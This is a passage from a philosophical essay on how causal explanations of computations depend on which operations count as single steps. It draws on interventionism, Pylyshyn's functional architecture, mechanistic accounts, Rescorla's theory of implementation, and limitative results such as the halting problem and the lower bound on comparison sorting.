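Settings of D1 and D2 also form an intervention algebra, but an investigator cannot freely combine them with settings of B1 and B2. Suppose "set B1 to 0" and "set D2 to 0" both count as single operations, and the input is again (1, 1, 0, 1). Setting B1 to 0 makes D2 equal to 1, and then setting D2 to 0 makes the output 0. In the opposite order, setting D2 to 0 has no visible effect because D2 is already 0. Setting B1 to 0 then leaves B2 at 0, which makes D2 and the output 1. Because the order matters, the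 two operations do not change separate variables. They do not change the same variable either, because the later change does not completely replace the earlier one. If B1 is set first, D1 stays at 0 after D2 is set. Under the laws, the investigator must therefore choose one collection of settings, but the laws do not determine which is right.

### Defining causes by elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, go further and use operations to define the direction of causation. They start from the objection that Woodward's account is circular, because we must already know what affects what to recognise an intervention.

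They imagine a box with several dials and the same number of knobs. To find out whether the third knob intervenes on whatever the third dial measures, we could open the box and follow the wires, but finding out how a knob acts on a voltage is the same sort of task as finding out how one voltage acts on another. In another version, the box contains rods and hinges whose positions constrain each other. Even if we can see the whole mechanism, we can't tell which variable a knob intervenes on, because we can describe the mechanism by various combinations of angles and positions. We face the same problem when we have the full wiring diagram of the XNOR circuit and want to know whether to use B2 or D2.

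They propose starting with a set of elementary actions. X then causes Y if every action in the set either changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y, or changes that relation but leaves X unchanged.

An urn holds 5 blue and 5 red balls. A player may swap a ball of one color for a ball of the other, or add or remove a red ball. A swap changes both numbers but keeps the total the same, so 5 and 5 might become 6 blue and 4 red. Adding a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. To change the number of blue balls alone, the player needs two actions, such as adding a red ball and then swapping it for a blue one.

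If the player may add and remove blue balls but not red ones, red causes blue instead of the reverse. The swaps are the same as before, but they now count as interventions on red. Janzing and Garrido Mejia extend the example to a long row of colours in which each swap exchanges neighbouring colours, and changing which end of the row the player can add to reverses every causal arrow. They admit that this seems paradoxical and that it conflicts with the usual idea that each causal mechanism is independent of the others. But they see no way to avoid this dependence on the other available actions when inspecting the hardware is not enough to determine what an action intervenes on.

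The urn example shows how a list of actions can settle a causal question that a list of quantities leaves open. We need something to settle such a question for the circuit. One could object that the urn doesn't involve causation, since only the player makes red balls appear when blue ones leave, but the example is useful here even if we accept that objection.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that their framework does not explain why some actions are elementary. They point out that computer scientists face a similar question when they count the elementary logical operations needed to solve a problem. For many purposes the choice of operations makes no difference, because the count grows with the size of the problem in the same way for any operations that a universal Turing machine can perform. But the choice can change the answer to a question about what would have happened in one particular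 run, as the two answers about the first pair of inputs show.

### Are variables enough?

An opponent could accept all of this about the circuit and still reject premise 4. They could argue that a causal model already defines what it is to set one of its variables, so we have to choose variables but never have to mention operations.

We have to mention basic operations when we describe an intervention on a computation. The theorem about intervention algebras shows that choosing variables also means choosing a collection of single operations, namely the settings of those variables. But the theorem works in both directions. We can derive the permissible changes from the registers or the registers from the permissible changes, so the theorem gives no reason to think that operations come before variables.

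The objection fails if "variable" means only a quantity with a clear range of values. The sum of the multiplier's two inputs is such a quantity, but "raise the sum by 1" does not describe a single change. If the inputs are 6 and 5, their sum is 11. Raising it to 12 could mean changing the 6 to 7, which gives a product of 35, or changing the 5 to 6, which gives 36.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives a similar medical example. In its simplified model, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the average heart disease score is twice LDL minus HDL. Raising LDL by 1 raises total cholesterol by 1 and the score by 2. Raising HDL by 1 also raises total cholesterol by 1, but lowers the score by 1. Someone who had only observed patients would predict that the score rises by half a point for each extra point of total cholesterol,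 which is wrong in both cases. So to ask a definite question about the effect of changing total cholesterol, we have to say how LDL and HDL change.

### A problem for every causal explanation

The trouble with choosing variables may have little to do with computation if it also arises in medicine. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's account allows far too many variables, because any feature that can take two values qualifies. She adds that every causal account of explanation faces some version of this problem.

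Her main example is a pigeon that pecks at red things and has just seen something scarlet. We would normally say that it pecked because the thing was red. Woodward has suggested that a good explanation is proportional, meaning that it cites a cause just enough for the effect. But a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" meets the wording of this requirement just as well as one whose values are "red" and "not red".

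Franklin-Hall then tries requiring the variable to cover every way the effect could come about. The best explanation now cites that the pigeon saw red, or had its chin tickled, or received food, or had an electrode stimulate its cerebellum, and so on. Also requiring stability, which means that the relation between cause and effect should hold under a wide range of background conditions, doesn't solve the problem, because we can build those conditions into the variable. The variable then has one value for all the complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck and another for all the rest, which meets every requirement but explains almost nothing.

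D2 in the recoded circuit is a variable of this kind. It has one value for all inputs that lead to an output of 1 and another for all the rest, and C copies it under any conditions. "The output was 0 because D2 was 0" is therefore proportional, complete and stable. "The output was 0 because the first pair matched" is less stable, because it holds only while the second pair does not match, but it gives more information about how the circuit could have reached its answer. So the less informative explanation is better by Franklin-Hall's standards, as it is in the pigeon example.

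Her argument supports premise 3, since it shows how much depends on the variables. It fits the conclusion less well, because basic operations are only one possible way to limit the variables. Franklin-Hall considers two others. One is to allow only variables that track natural properties, an idea she associates with the philosopher David Lewis. She worries that in practice philosophers would just take the natural properties from existing science. Basic operations face a similar problem. If researchers take their list of operations from the algorithm they hope to find, the list cannot support the claim that the machine runs that algorithm.

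The other limit comes from the philosopher John Campbell, who prefers "control variables", meaning variables that people can currently manipulate. We can change what someone does much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so his limit favours psychological explanations of behaviour. It is less helpful for a neural network, because a researcher with access to every activation can make the coordinated changes as well as the simple ones, and so could control both B1 and D1. Basic operations would set a stricter limit if we had an independent way to identify them.

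### When no experiment can count against a model

Jørgensen and colleagues raise the remaining objection, that grounding causality in actions has technical faults, although their main result helps the argument more than it harms it. They begin with a dialogue in which Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar tries other actions until one leaves A unchanged, and Sofia declares her prediction correct.

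It would have come out correct even if B caused A, because Sofia rejects every action that would count against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action counts as a given intervention if and only if it has the effects the model predicts for that intervention. Then every model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment.

The same move is possible with the circuit. Suppose an engineer builds the recoded circuit, and a colleague believes that it compares pairs, as the original circuit does. The colleague predicts that setting B1 to 0 will change the output. The engineer sets D1 to 0, and the output stays the same. The colleague can reply that the engineer changed B2 as well as B1, which is true under the translation. They can settle the disagreement only by agreeing in advance on what counts as a single change.

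Could some general principle do that for them? Jørgensen and colleagues list four conditions that look reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the results of a certain intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions that have different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables, beyond those the model allows, does not count as an intervention.

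They prove that any principle that meets all four requirements is the circular one, at least for actions that make an observable difference, so avoiding the circularity means dropping or weakening at least one requirement. One of their suggestions is to accept only the simplest action that would bring about a given intervention. If volunteers take up smoking for a study and also start to exercise, we can't learn from the result what smoking alone does. The suggestion excludes this case because taking up smoking without the exercise is a simpler change. But it needs a measure of simplicity that does not come from the model under test. In one of their examples, a figure can walk to any of six places, three on the left and three on the right, with different rewards. Whether a model correctly predicts the effect of going left depends on whether the simplest way to go left is to take the shortest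 walk or to pick one of the three places on the left at random.

One of their narrower objections to Janzing and Garrido Mejia is that the definition for several variables requires at least one elementary action for each variable. Suppose doctors want to know how a treatment affects recovery, and a patient's age influences both. No action changes a patient's age, so the causal model does not meet the definition, even though it may predict the effects of treatment well. Dropping this requirement avoids the problem.

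The definition also depends on whether an action left the relation between two variables unchanged, which the data may not show. Imagine that X has always been 0, and that Y has been 1 in 40 per cent of cases. Someone sets X to 1, and Y is now 1 in 60 per cent of cases. Perhaps Y always depended on X in this way, or perhaps the action changed how it depends on X. Nobody had observed Y with X at 1 before, so there are no earlier results to compare with the new ones. Jørgensen and colleagues instead compare the results with the rules stated in the model. This problem does not affect the circuits, because their rules cover every combination of values, including those that never occur without interference.

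A more serious challenge arises from Jørgensen and colleagues' remarks on causal abstraction, the practice of treating a simpler causal model as a summary of a detailed one. We usually explain an intervention on the simpler model as an intervention on the detailed one. But then we need to know what counts as an intervention on the detailed model, which seems to call for a still more detailed model, and so on without end. Jørgensen and colleagues consider artificial neural networks an exception. Engineers build a network to be a causal model, so there seems to be no doubt about what an intervention is at the level of its units.

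The exception holds because we already know which steps the network takes at the level of individual units, and it covers only that level. A researcher who wants to say that the network compares two pairs still has to choose between B2, D2 and other recodings of the activations.

### "Requires" or "is relative to"?

According to the thesis, every what-if question about a machine's workings depends on the operations that the machine performs as single steps. This is partly right. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the question of whether registering a mismatch in the first pair would have changed the output has no definite answer until we fix what else must stay the same. Fixing that amounts to choosing a collection of single operations, so in this sense a causal explanation of a computation requires such a collection.

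But the argument does not show that the collection must consist of the machine's own steps. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, say that such a recoding looks "impeccable" from a purely interventionist point of view. An investigator can use it to answer every what-if question that can be asked in the simpler model's terms, and to control the machine completely in those terms. They are therefore inclined to say that the recoded circuit does implement the original one. They add that the original algorithm may still explain little about such a device, especially if we want to predict what it will do with new kinds of input or after further training. But they hold that we cannot rule out such recodings altogether without appealing to something besides manipulation and control.

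We should therefore replace "requires" with "is relative to". An explanation of an output by an algorithm is relative to a collection of changes that count as single changes, and two explanations that use different collections can both be true, even when they seem to give opposite answers to the same question. This is weaker than the original thesis, and it creates a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm a machine really runs. Suppose the engineer has built the recoded circuit from one gate with two inputs and another with four. The engineer would like to say that, because nothing in the device depends on D1, it does not compare the two pairs and then compare the results, but saying so requires a reason to treat the gates as the steps.

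## What makes an operation basic

The engineer who built the recoded circuit needs a reason to treat its gates as the steps, rather than the transistors that make up each gate. Psychologists don't even have a list of parts to start from, because nobody designed the brain. They have had to ask which mental operations are single steps, and what would count as evidence for an answer.

### A fixed architecture

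The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that basic operations belong to a system's functional architecture, the set of operations it has whatever its task. He compared describing an architecture to writing the manual for a programming language. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, explains why psychology needs a functional architecture. Suppose we explain remembering by one process that stores items and another that searches through them. We then have to explain storing and searching, and if each explanation introduces further mental processes, there will always be more to explain. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised this regress as an objection to theories that explain intelligence by mental rules. The regress ends only at operations that we can explain physically, without dividing them into smaller operations.

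Colour vision is an example. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the eye has three kinds of nerve fibre, sensitive to red, green and blue, and that every colour we see results from a combination of their activity. He admitted there was no anatomical evidence for these fibres. In the twentieth century, researchers found three kinds of cone cell, whose pigments respond most strongly at the wavelengths the theory required. A pigment molecule changes shape when it absorbs light, which starts a signal in the cell. That explanation belongs to chemistry, so the regress ends there.

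In Pylyshyn's terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same architecture. He held that devices with different architectures generally cannot run the same algorithm directly. Block's multiplier, for example, adds 6 in one step. A machine that can only add 1 can imitate it, but must go through 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 to get from 12 to 18. Someone could stop this machine at 15 and change the number, but Block's multiplier has no intermediate step at which to do this.

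Timing a mind is one way to find out which steps it takes. In an experiment published in 1969, Saul Sternberg gave people a short list to remember and then asked whether another item was on it. If people check the list one item at a time and stop when they find a match, they will on average find it about halfway through, so each extra item on the list should add half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. If they always check the whole list, each extra item should add the same time to both. Sternberg found the second pattern and concluded that people check the whole list. Timing would also distinguish the two ways of multiplying described earlier. To multiply 6 by 1,000, Block's program performs 1,000 additions, while an Egyptian scribe needs nine doublings and five additions.

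Pylyshyn used timing to argue that mental rotation is not a basic operation. Psychologists had found that people take longer to rotate a mental image through a larger angle, which suggested that rotation is one of the mind's basic operations. Pylyshyn objected in *What has language to do with perception?* (1978) that the speed also depends on the figure and the task. We can explain these differences only by describing smaller steps that carry out the rotation, so the rotation itself is not basic.

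Pylyshyn's best-known test, from *Computation and cognition* (1980), requires every basic operation to be cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs, goals and inferences cannot influence it. He reasoned that what people know and want changes all the time, while the architecture stays the same.

Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, concentrate on one place in their mental image of it, and then move to another place. They took longer when the places were further apart, and Kosslyn attributed this to a built-in spatial property of mental images. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment and got the same result, but suspected that the instructions had caused it. People had to press a button when they "arrived", which may have led them to think that moving should take time. Bannon then asked only for the compass direction from the first place to the second, and distance no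 longer made any difference. Changing what people believed about the task had changed the result, so Pylyshyn concluded that scanning an image is not a basic operation.

An operation that fails this test is probably not basic, but one that passes may not be basic either. Pylyshyn distinguished the architecture from "compiled skills", which change gradually with learning and whose intermediate states are not available to the rest of the system. New beliefs might affect such a skill as little as they affect a built-in operation, even though the skill consists of many steps.

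Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence for the architecture because a theorist who can choose the operations freely can make almost any theory fit. He said that one can program any "crackpot theory" by calling one part of the program "consciousness" and another "the mind's eye". Suppose a psychologist claims that people multiply by repeated addition, but finds that they take no longer to multiply 6 by 9 than 6 by 4. The psychologist could save the theory by declaring that people can add 6 up to nine times in a single step. To rule this out, we need evidence from other tasks about what people can do in one step. Pylyshyn therefore asked researchers to test the operations separately from the algorithm, and to show that the operations stay the same across all tasks.

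Even a detailed record of someone's thoughts does not solve the problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a person to think aloud while working out which digit each letter stands for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They turned the recording into a chart of 238 states of knowledge and wrote a program with 14 rules, which reproduced about 80 per cent of the chart. The match is impressive, but they had derived the rules from the same chart. It also compares undisturbed runs, and in the two versions of the XNOR circuit, B1 and D1 have the same value in every undisturbed run too.

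### Operations that the executor supplies

The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich defines algorithms relative to the tools available for carrying them out. To divide a line in half with a ruler and compass, we draw a circle centered on each end and passing through the other, then join the two points where the circles cross. Drawing a circle is a single step because we have a compass, and without one we couldn't follow these instructions.

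*Means-Fit Effectivity* (Gurevich, 2020) begins with a problem that Joseph Shoenfield noticed in his 1967 logic textbook. Defining a calculable function as one whose values we can reach by a series of steps is circular, because each step must itself be calculable. Shoenfield's answer was that a single step must be very simple. Gurevich adds that, apart from the input, an algorithm may start with only certain basic operations.

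To make this precise, Gurevich uses abstract state machines, the formalism that Miłkowski also prefers. The state of such a machine consists of functions. Some serve as variables that the program can change, while others stay fixed. Gurevich calls a fixed function intrinsic if the underlying machinery reliably provides it, and extrinsic if it comes from outside with no guarantee that it is reliable. An algorithm is effective relative to its machinery if it has no extrinsic functions.

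An algorithm uses both kinds of fixed function in the same way, by supplying values and receiving an answer. So we can't tell from "6 × 5" in a program whether the machine multiplies in one step, runs a long subroutine or sends the problem to another computer. To know what we could change during the multiplication, we have to know how the machine does it. Gurevich also proves that an algorithm can do without any extrinsic function that is itself effective. Replacing such a function with a series of intrinsic operations leaves the output the same but adds intermediate values that we could change.

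Gurevich's definition tells us what we have to specify, but it is not a method for discovering the operations of an unfamiliar machine. Nor does a list of operations settle every question about which algorithm a program expresses. Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, consider programs that can only read a register containing 0 or 1, set it to 0 or 1, jump ahead and stop. They regard two programs as the same algorithm if they behave in the same way when they run. They also allow three differences:

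- The programs may number their working registers differently.
- One program may exchange 0 and 1 throughout in a working register.
- Two successive instructions may swap places if their order never matters.

They are unsure whether adding an instruction that can never affect the result produces a different algorithm, and they expect their definition to capture the ordinary idea only partly. But none of these differences mixes the contents of two registers, as translating between the pair B1, B2 and the pair D1, D2 does. If each of those variables has its own register, we have no reason under these criteria to think the original and recoded circuits run the same algorithm.

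### One multiplication at four levels

In an ordinary computer, the same operation can be one step in one description and many steps in another. Suppose a program contains the line "area = width × height", where the width is 6 and the height is 5. In the programming language, the multiplication is a single step. We can work out that the area would have been 35 if the width had been 7, or 11 if the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign.

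To carry out this line, a typical processor loads the 6 and the 5 from memory into two registers, multiplies them and stores 30 in memory. Loading creates a second copy of the width. If someone changes the copy in the register to 7 just before the multiplication, the area becomes 35, although the width in memory is still 6. We cannot describe this change in terms of the line of code, which refers to only one width.

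The multiplication also consists of steps. In binary, 6 is 110 and 5 is 101. A simple multiplier starts with a total of 0 and goes through the digits of 5 from right to left. The rightmost digit is 1, so it adds 6 to the total. It shifts 110 one place to the left, which makes 12, but adds nothing because the next digit is 0. It shifts again, which makes 24, and adds this because the leftmost digit is 1, bringing the total to 30. This is the scribe's method of doubling, in binary. If the second shift had not happened, the multiplier would have added 12 instead of 24, and the result would have been 18.

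Logic gates perform the additions. The simplest adding circuit, a half-adder, adds two binary digits. One gate produces the sum digit, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An AND gate produces the carry, which is 1 if both inputs are 1. For longer numbers, the circuit must also add the carry from the column to the right. Adding 6 and 24, or 00110 and 11000 in binary, produces no carries. If a faulty gate had carried a 1 out of the twos column, the result would have been 34.

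| Level | Examples of single steps | What if...? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of code | Multiply | The width had been 7 | 35 |
| Machine instructions | Load, multiply, store | The register had changed to 7 after loading | 35, with the width in memory still 6 |
| Shift and add | Shift, add, check a digit | The second shift had not happened | 18 |
| Logic gates | AND, OR | The twos column had carried a 1 | 34 |

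These answers do not contradict each other, because they are about different changes. The lower levels allow changes that the higher ones cannot describe, but they are not better for every purpose. If the programmer typed a plus sign by mistake and got 11, every gate worked correctly. To explain the error, we need to say that a multiplication sign would have given 30. We could describe the same correction as a change in many separate voltages, but that description would make it hard to see what went wrong.

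The question someone asks determines which level is useful, but not whether the machine has that level. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can multiply two known numbers in advance. If the width and height never change, the compiled program can store their product, 30. Nobody can then change a register immediately before the multiplication, because the machine doesn't multiply anything when the program runs. The line of code still gives the correct area, but it no longer describes a step that the machine takes.

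The level can also be incomplete. A Turing machine begins with all its input on the tape, so a Turing machine model of a word processor has no step at which someone presses a key. To ask what would have happened if the user had pressed the key a moment later, we need an execution model, which describes the parts of a machine and how they run a program. The model has to treat receiving a key press as a step.

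"Basic" is therefore relative to a level, so the engineer is right about the recoded circuit's steps at one level but could be wrong about those at the next. If the gate with four inputs counts as one step, the circuit does not compare the two pairs and then compare the results. But that gate might consist of three smaller XNOR gates. If they are arranged like the original circuit, the device makes both comparisons inside the gate, and an engineer who opened it could change the output by forcing the wire for the first pair to 0. If the smaller gates instead compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, the device makes the comparisons of the rival circuit.

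### Where computation stops

Some philosophers argue that computation has a lowest level. Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, calls the parts at this level primitive computing components. We can explain how such a part works, but not in terms of smaller computations. Logic gates are the standard example in digital computers. We use physics to explain how a gate turns inputs into outputs, by describing how currents flow through its transistors.

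Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate something according to a rule, where the material it manipulates does not matter. Mousetraps do not compute because, although they can be built in many ways, they all need a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another can use voltages, gears or anything else with enough distinguishable states.

This definition excludes a lot, but it does not make it entirely clear that gates are the lowest level of computation. Engineers often treat a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, and two switches in series can form an AND gate. If we count turning a switch on or off as a computation, gates are not the lowest level. But the voltages inside a real transistor vary continuously, so treating it as a switch is only an approximation.

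Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, develops Piccinini's account by asking how we should choose the basic components. Mechanists usually find out which parts matter by blocking or stimulating a part to see whether the output changes, and by running the whole mechanism to see whether the part becomes active. But they do each experiment on a particular device, and a half-adder can be built from transistors or from vacuum tubes. Experiments on the vacuum-tube version will show that the heating element in each tube matters, and we learn nothing from this about the transistor version.

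Fuentes therefore adds the condition that an explanation of a computation should use "generalized basic components", which are common to a whole class of computing systems and do not break down into smaller computations. For the half-adder, these are logic gates. Which components are basic also depends on the formalism. One can also describe digital computation using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours, and the basic components are then the cells and their rules.

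Fuentes wants to explain as many systems as possible with the fewest kinds of component. That is a good reason for engineers to learn about logic gates, but it is little evidence about how a particular machine works, because its steps do not depend on how other machines work. Fuentes avoids part of this problem by requiring experiments on actual devices first, then using the general components to decide which of the resulting details to leave out.

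In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, each cell is either on or off, and a simple rule determines its next state from the states of its neighbours. A block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells can be arranged to behave like a single cell that updates once every 35,328 steps. A large grid of these blocks follows the same rule, and can be used to build still larger blocks. The rule is then basic for a small cell, but for a block it is the result of an enormous number of steps. To identify the basic operation here, we have to name the operation and say whether we mean the cells or the blocks.

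Critics have asked whether such abstract descriptions count as mechanisms. Haimovici argues that mechanists who leave out the physical details have only a sketch of a mechanism, while those who include them have an explanation that no longer applies to every device that performs the computation. Chirimuuta similarly argues that mechanists are committed to treating more detail as always better. Fuentes replies that an explanation differs from a sketch in how it divides the work, not in how much detail it gives. An explanation has to divide the work as the machine actually does, whereas a sketch may describe only one way the work could be divided.

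This is a good reply, and it fits the compiler example. If a program only stores 30, a description that includes a multiplication is wrong, however much detail we add. We can correctly describe a half-adder as two gates without mentioning transistors. But the reply doesn't help us choose between two correct levels, such as the cells and the blocks in the Game of Life.

### Whether the meaning of symbols matters

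People who agree that a gate is a basic component may still disagree about which operation it performs. For example, a gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, has two logical descriptions, as does Block's gate with 4 and 7 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts stands for 1 | If 5 volts stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
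| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The fourth column describes an AND gate and the fifth an OR gate. Hutto, Myin and colleagues report in *The Cognitive Basis of Computation* that Sprevak uses this example to argue that AND and OR gates differ in what their states represent. If that is right, we cannot say which operation the gate performs until we know what its voltages represent.

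Mechanists such as Piccinini answer that we can identify a computation without mentioning meaning. The gate treats all voltages near 5 volts alike and all those near 0 alike, and it produces a high output only when both inputs are high. On their view, this fully describes the computation, so we don't need to call it "and" or "or".

The mechanists' answer is convincing for questions about what would have happened. Suppose the gate controls a safe with two keys. Turning a key puts one input at 5 volts, and the safe opens when the output is at 5 volts. Saying that the safe opens if one key *and* the other are turned describes the same dependence as saying that it stays shut if one key *or* the other is not turned. If one key had not been turned, the safe would have stayed shut, whichever voltage we call 1. Under Bergstra and Middelburg's criteria, exchanging 0 and 1 in the working registers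 likewise leaves the algorithm the same. The criteria exclude this exchange for inputs and outputs, where it can change the function computed.

Rescorla's theory in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* is harder for the mechanists to accommodate. On this theory, a physical system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it. The system must be able to enter the states in the model and, as Chalmers also requires, must be such that it would move between them reliably even in situations that never arise.

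Rescorla explains the theory with a story in which an architect asks an engineer for a lift controller with four states, where the door is open or closed and the lift is on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box that has a door and a red light but never moves. The light switches on or off whenever the lift should have changed floors. The engineer says that the box implements the controller because its states match the controller's formal structure, and the architect fires the engineer. Rescorla sides with the architect, because the instructions are about floors and the box cannot travel between them.

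Rescorla does not think every computation involves meaning. The lift can follow its instructions about doors and floors without representing anything. Other instructions concern what symbols stand for. One of Rescorla's examples is a machine that uses Euclid's method to find the largest number that divides two others exactly. It has three registers, and its basic operations include testing whether a register contains 0 and finding the remainder from dividing one number by another.

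Two physically identical machines could be used in two societies, one of which writes numbers in base 10 and the other in base 13. Each machine has the numeral 115 in one register and 20 in another, and puts 15 in the third. In base 10 this is correct, because 115 divided by 20 leaves a remainder of 15. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but 187 divided by 26 leaves a remainder of 5. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine carries out the instruction to find the remainder, so only the first implements the model.

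Rescorla objects to the reply that the instruction is really about numerals and that both machines follow it, because this changes what computer scientists mean. "Add 1" is the same instruction in any notation, whereas "replace each decimal numeral with the next one" applies only to decimal notation. A programmer who moves from a decimal machine to a binary one would normally say that both can add 1.

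Rescorla accepts that implementation is relative to how people use a model, but denies that this makes it subjective. The meaning of a recipe also depends on what its readers mean by "add salt", but whether the cook added any is still a fact. The comparison works well when people already share an interpretation of the instructions. Rescorla does not define how a model gets its instructions and sees no need to, because scientists use concepts such as force and virus without reducing them to anything else.

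Hutto and colleagues raise a problem for anyone who holds that all computation requires meaning and that computation explains thought. On this view, the meaning cannot come from social practices such as writing numbers in base 10, because these practices already require people who think. Hutto and colleagues argue that nobody has a satisfactory account of where else it would come from. They are also sceptical of Piccinini's alternative, because they do not see how a physical process in the brain could manipulate something abstract. But Piccinini need not say that it does, because a gate manipulates voltages, and only our description of the gate is abstract, in that it leaves out what the voltages are made of.

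In Rescorla's example, the societies that use the two machines give the numerals their meaning, so the problem does not arise. The remaining question is what this meaning adds to a causal explanation. If someone changes the numeral 20 to 21, both machines put 10 in the third register. We can predict this, and explain why each machine produced 15 before the change, without knowing which base its users write numerals in. But to explain why people in the first society get correct remainders and those in the second do not, we have to mention what the numerals stand for.

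## Computational explanations that may not need basic operations

Nobody has written a program that can examine any other program, together with its input, and report whether it will ever finish running, and nobody ever will. Computer scientists explain why by citing a theorem, without mentioning the steps of any particular machine. Curtis-Trudel (2023), in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, calls this a limitative explanation. It explains our failure to solve a problem by showing that no computation can solve it, or that none can do so within certain limits on time or memory.

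### Why no program solves the halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining whether any given program will halt. No program can solve it. Suppose that a program H did. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as input and uses H to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever. If H outputs no, D halts. Now suppose D receives its own text. If D halts, H must have output yes, so D loops forever. If D loops forever, H must have output no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

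This proof works for any programming language in which one program can use another, check its answer and go into a loop, whether or not the language has multiplication as a single step. Turing proved his result for machines that read and write one symbol at a time, and a modern processor handles 32 or 64 binary digits at once. But each kind of machine can imitate the other, so a solution for one would give us one for the other. Curtis-Trudel uses this to explain why Turing's theorem applies to machines with different basic operations.

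The theorem also explains some failures that seem unrelated to halting. Nobody can write a compiler that always produces the shortest program with the same outputs as the original. The shortest program that never halts is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. Such a compiler would have to reduce every program that never halts to this instruction, so it would have to recognise them all, which the theorem rules out.

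Operations still matter in a broader sense, because to apply the theorem to a machine we have to know that its operations are of the ordinary finite kind, though not which ones they are. Some restricted languages allow only loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance. Every program in such a language halts, so the halting problem for these programs is trivial. At the other extreme, a hypothetical machine could take one second over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds, so we could find out whether an ordinary program halts by running it on this machine for two seconds. Curtis-Trudel mentions such machines but doubts that they tell us much about what people can actually calculate.

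We also have to imagine that the machine has unlimited memory. A machine with ten binary digits of memory, including its record of its place in the program, has only 1,024 possible configurations. If it has not halted after 1,024 steps, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. So the halting problem for machines with a known amount of memory is solvable in principle. Curtis-Trudel replies that the limit on memory is an accident of circumstances, and that ignoring it shows what a set of operations can achieve. This reply is reasonable, but the theorem then does not fully explain why we can't check programs on a real laptop. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 69 billion configurations, which is too many for us to wait for one to recur.

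Curtis-Trudel compares the theorem that no program can solve the halting problem to the fact that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The layout of the bridges made this mathematically impossible, whatever the laws of physics. He argues that neither mechanistic nor interventionist accounts capture explanations of this kind, because the theorem holds for machines with entirely different parts, and no change to a program would enable it to solve the problem.

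An interventionist can accept this, since Woodward's account is about causal explanation and nobody claims that the theorem causes anything. Some philosophers have tried to extend the account to non-causal explanations, usually by keeping the what-if questions and dropping the interventions. Emmerson (2021) argues in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation* that interventions can have a role in some non-causal explanations too. The bridges of Königsberg illustrate how this might work. If the city had built one more bridge between any two of its four districts, the walk would have been possible. Building a bridge is an ordinary intervention, but the new layout makes the walk possible as a matter of mathematics. Similarly, an engineer could remove unlimited loops from a programming language to make its halting problem solvable. Neither explanation involves the intermediate steps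 of a particular run, so we don't need to say what those steps are.

### Sorting with and without comparisons

Limits on the time a computation takes can depend much more closely on the basic operations, as they do for sorting, but some limits do not. If a problem takes exponential time on a Turing machine, it also takes exponential time on an ordinary processor, because each can simulate the other without slowing down too much.

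Suppose a program must sort five different items and can get information about their order only by comparing two at a time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons have at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of results, too few to distinguish 120 orders. Seven comparisons have up to 128. In general, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders, which is about 6.9 here.

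Seven comparisons are also enough. We compare two items, compare another two, and then compare the larger items from the two pairs. We now know the order of three items and that a fourth is smaller than the largest of them. Two more comparisons place the fifth item among the three, and another two place the fourth.

Counting sort avoids this limit. If the items are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the program sets up ten counters, all at 0. For the list 7, 2, 9, 0, 4, it adds 1 to counter 7, then to counter 2, and so on. It then goes through the counters in order and writes down the number of each counter that contains a 1, which gives 0, 2, 4, 7, 9. It never compares two items. Going directly to the right counter has ten possible results instead of two, so the argument about comparisons does not apply. To sort a million different numbers between 1 and 2 million, a program that relies on comparing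 items needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, while counting sort makes a million additions and checks 2 million counters.

An explanation of why a programmer can't sort five items with at most six comparisons in the worst case has to include which operations the program may use. It also depends on the level of description. Inside the machine, a circuit finds counter 7 by examining the binary digits of 7. If examining one binary digit counts as a step, each step has only two possible results, and the lower limit of seven steps applies again. Counting sort takes well over seven, because examining five numbers with four binary digits each requires at least 20 steps.

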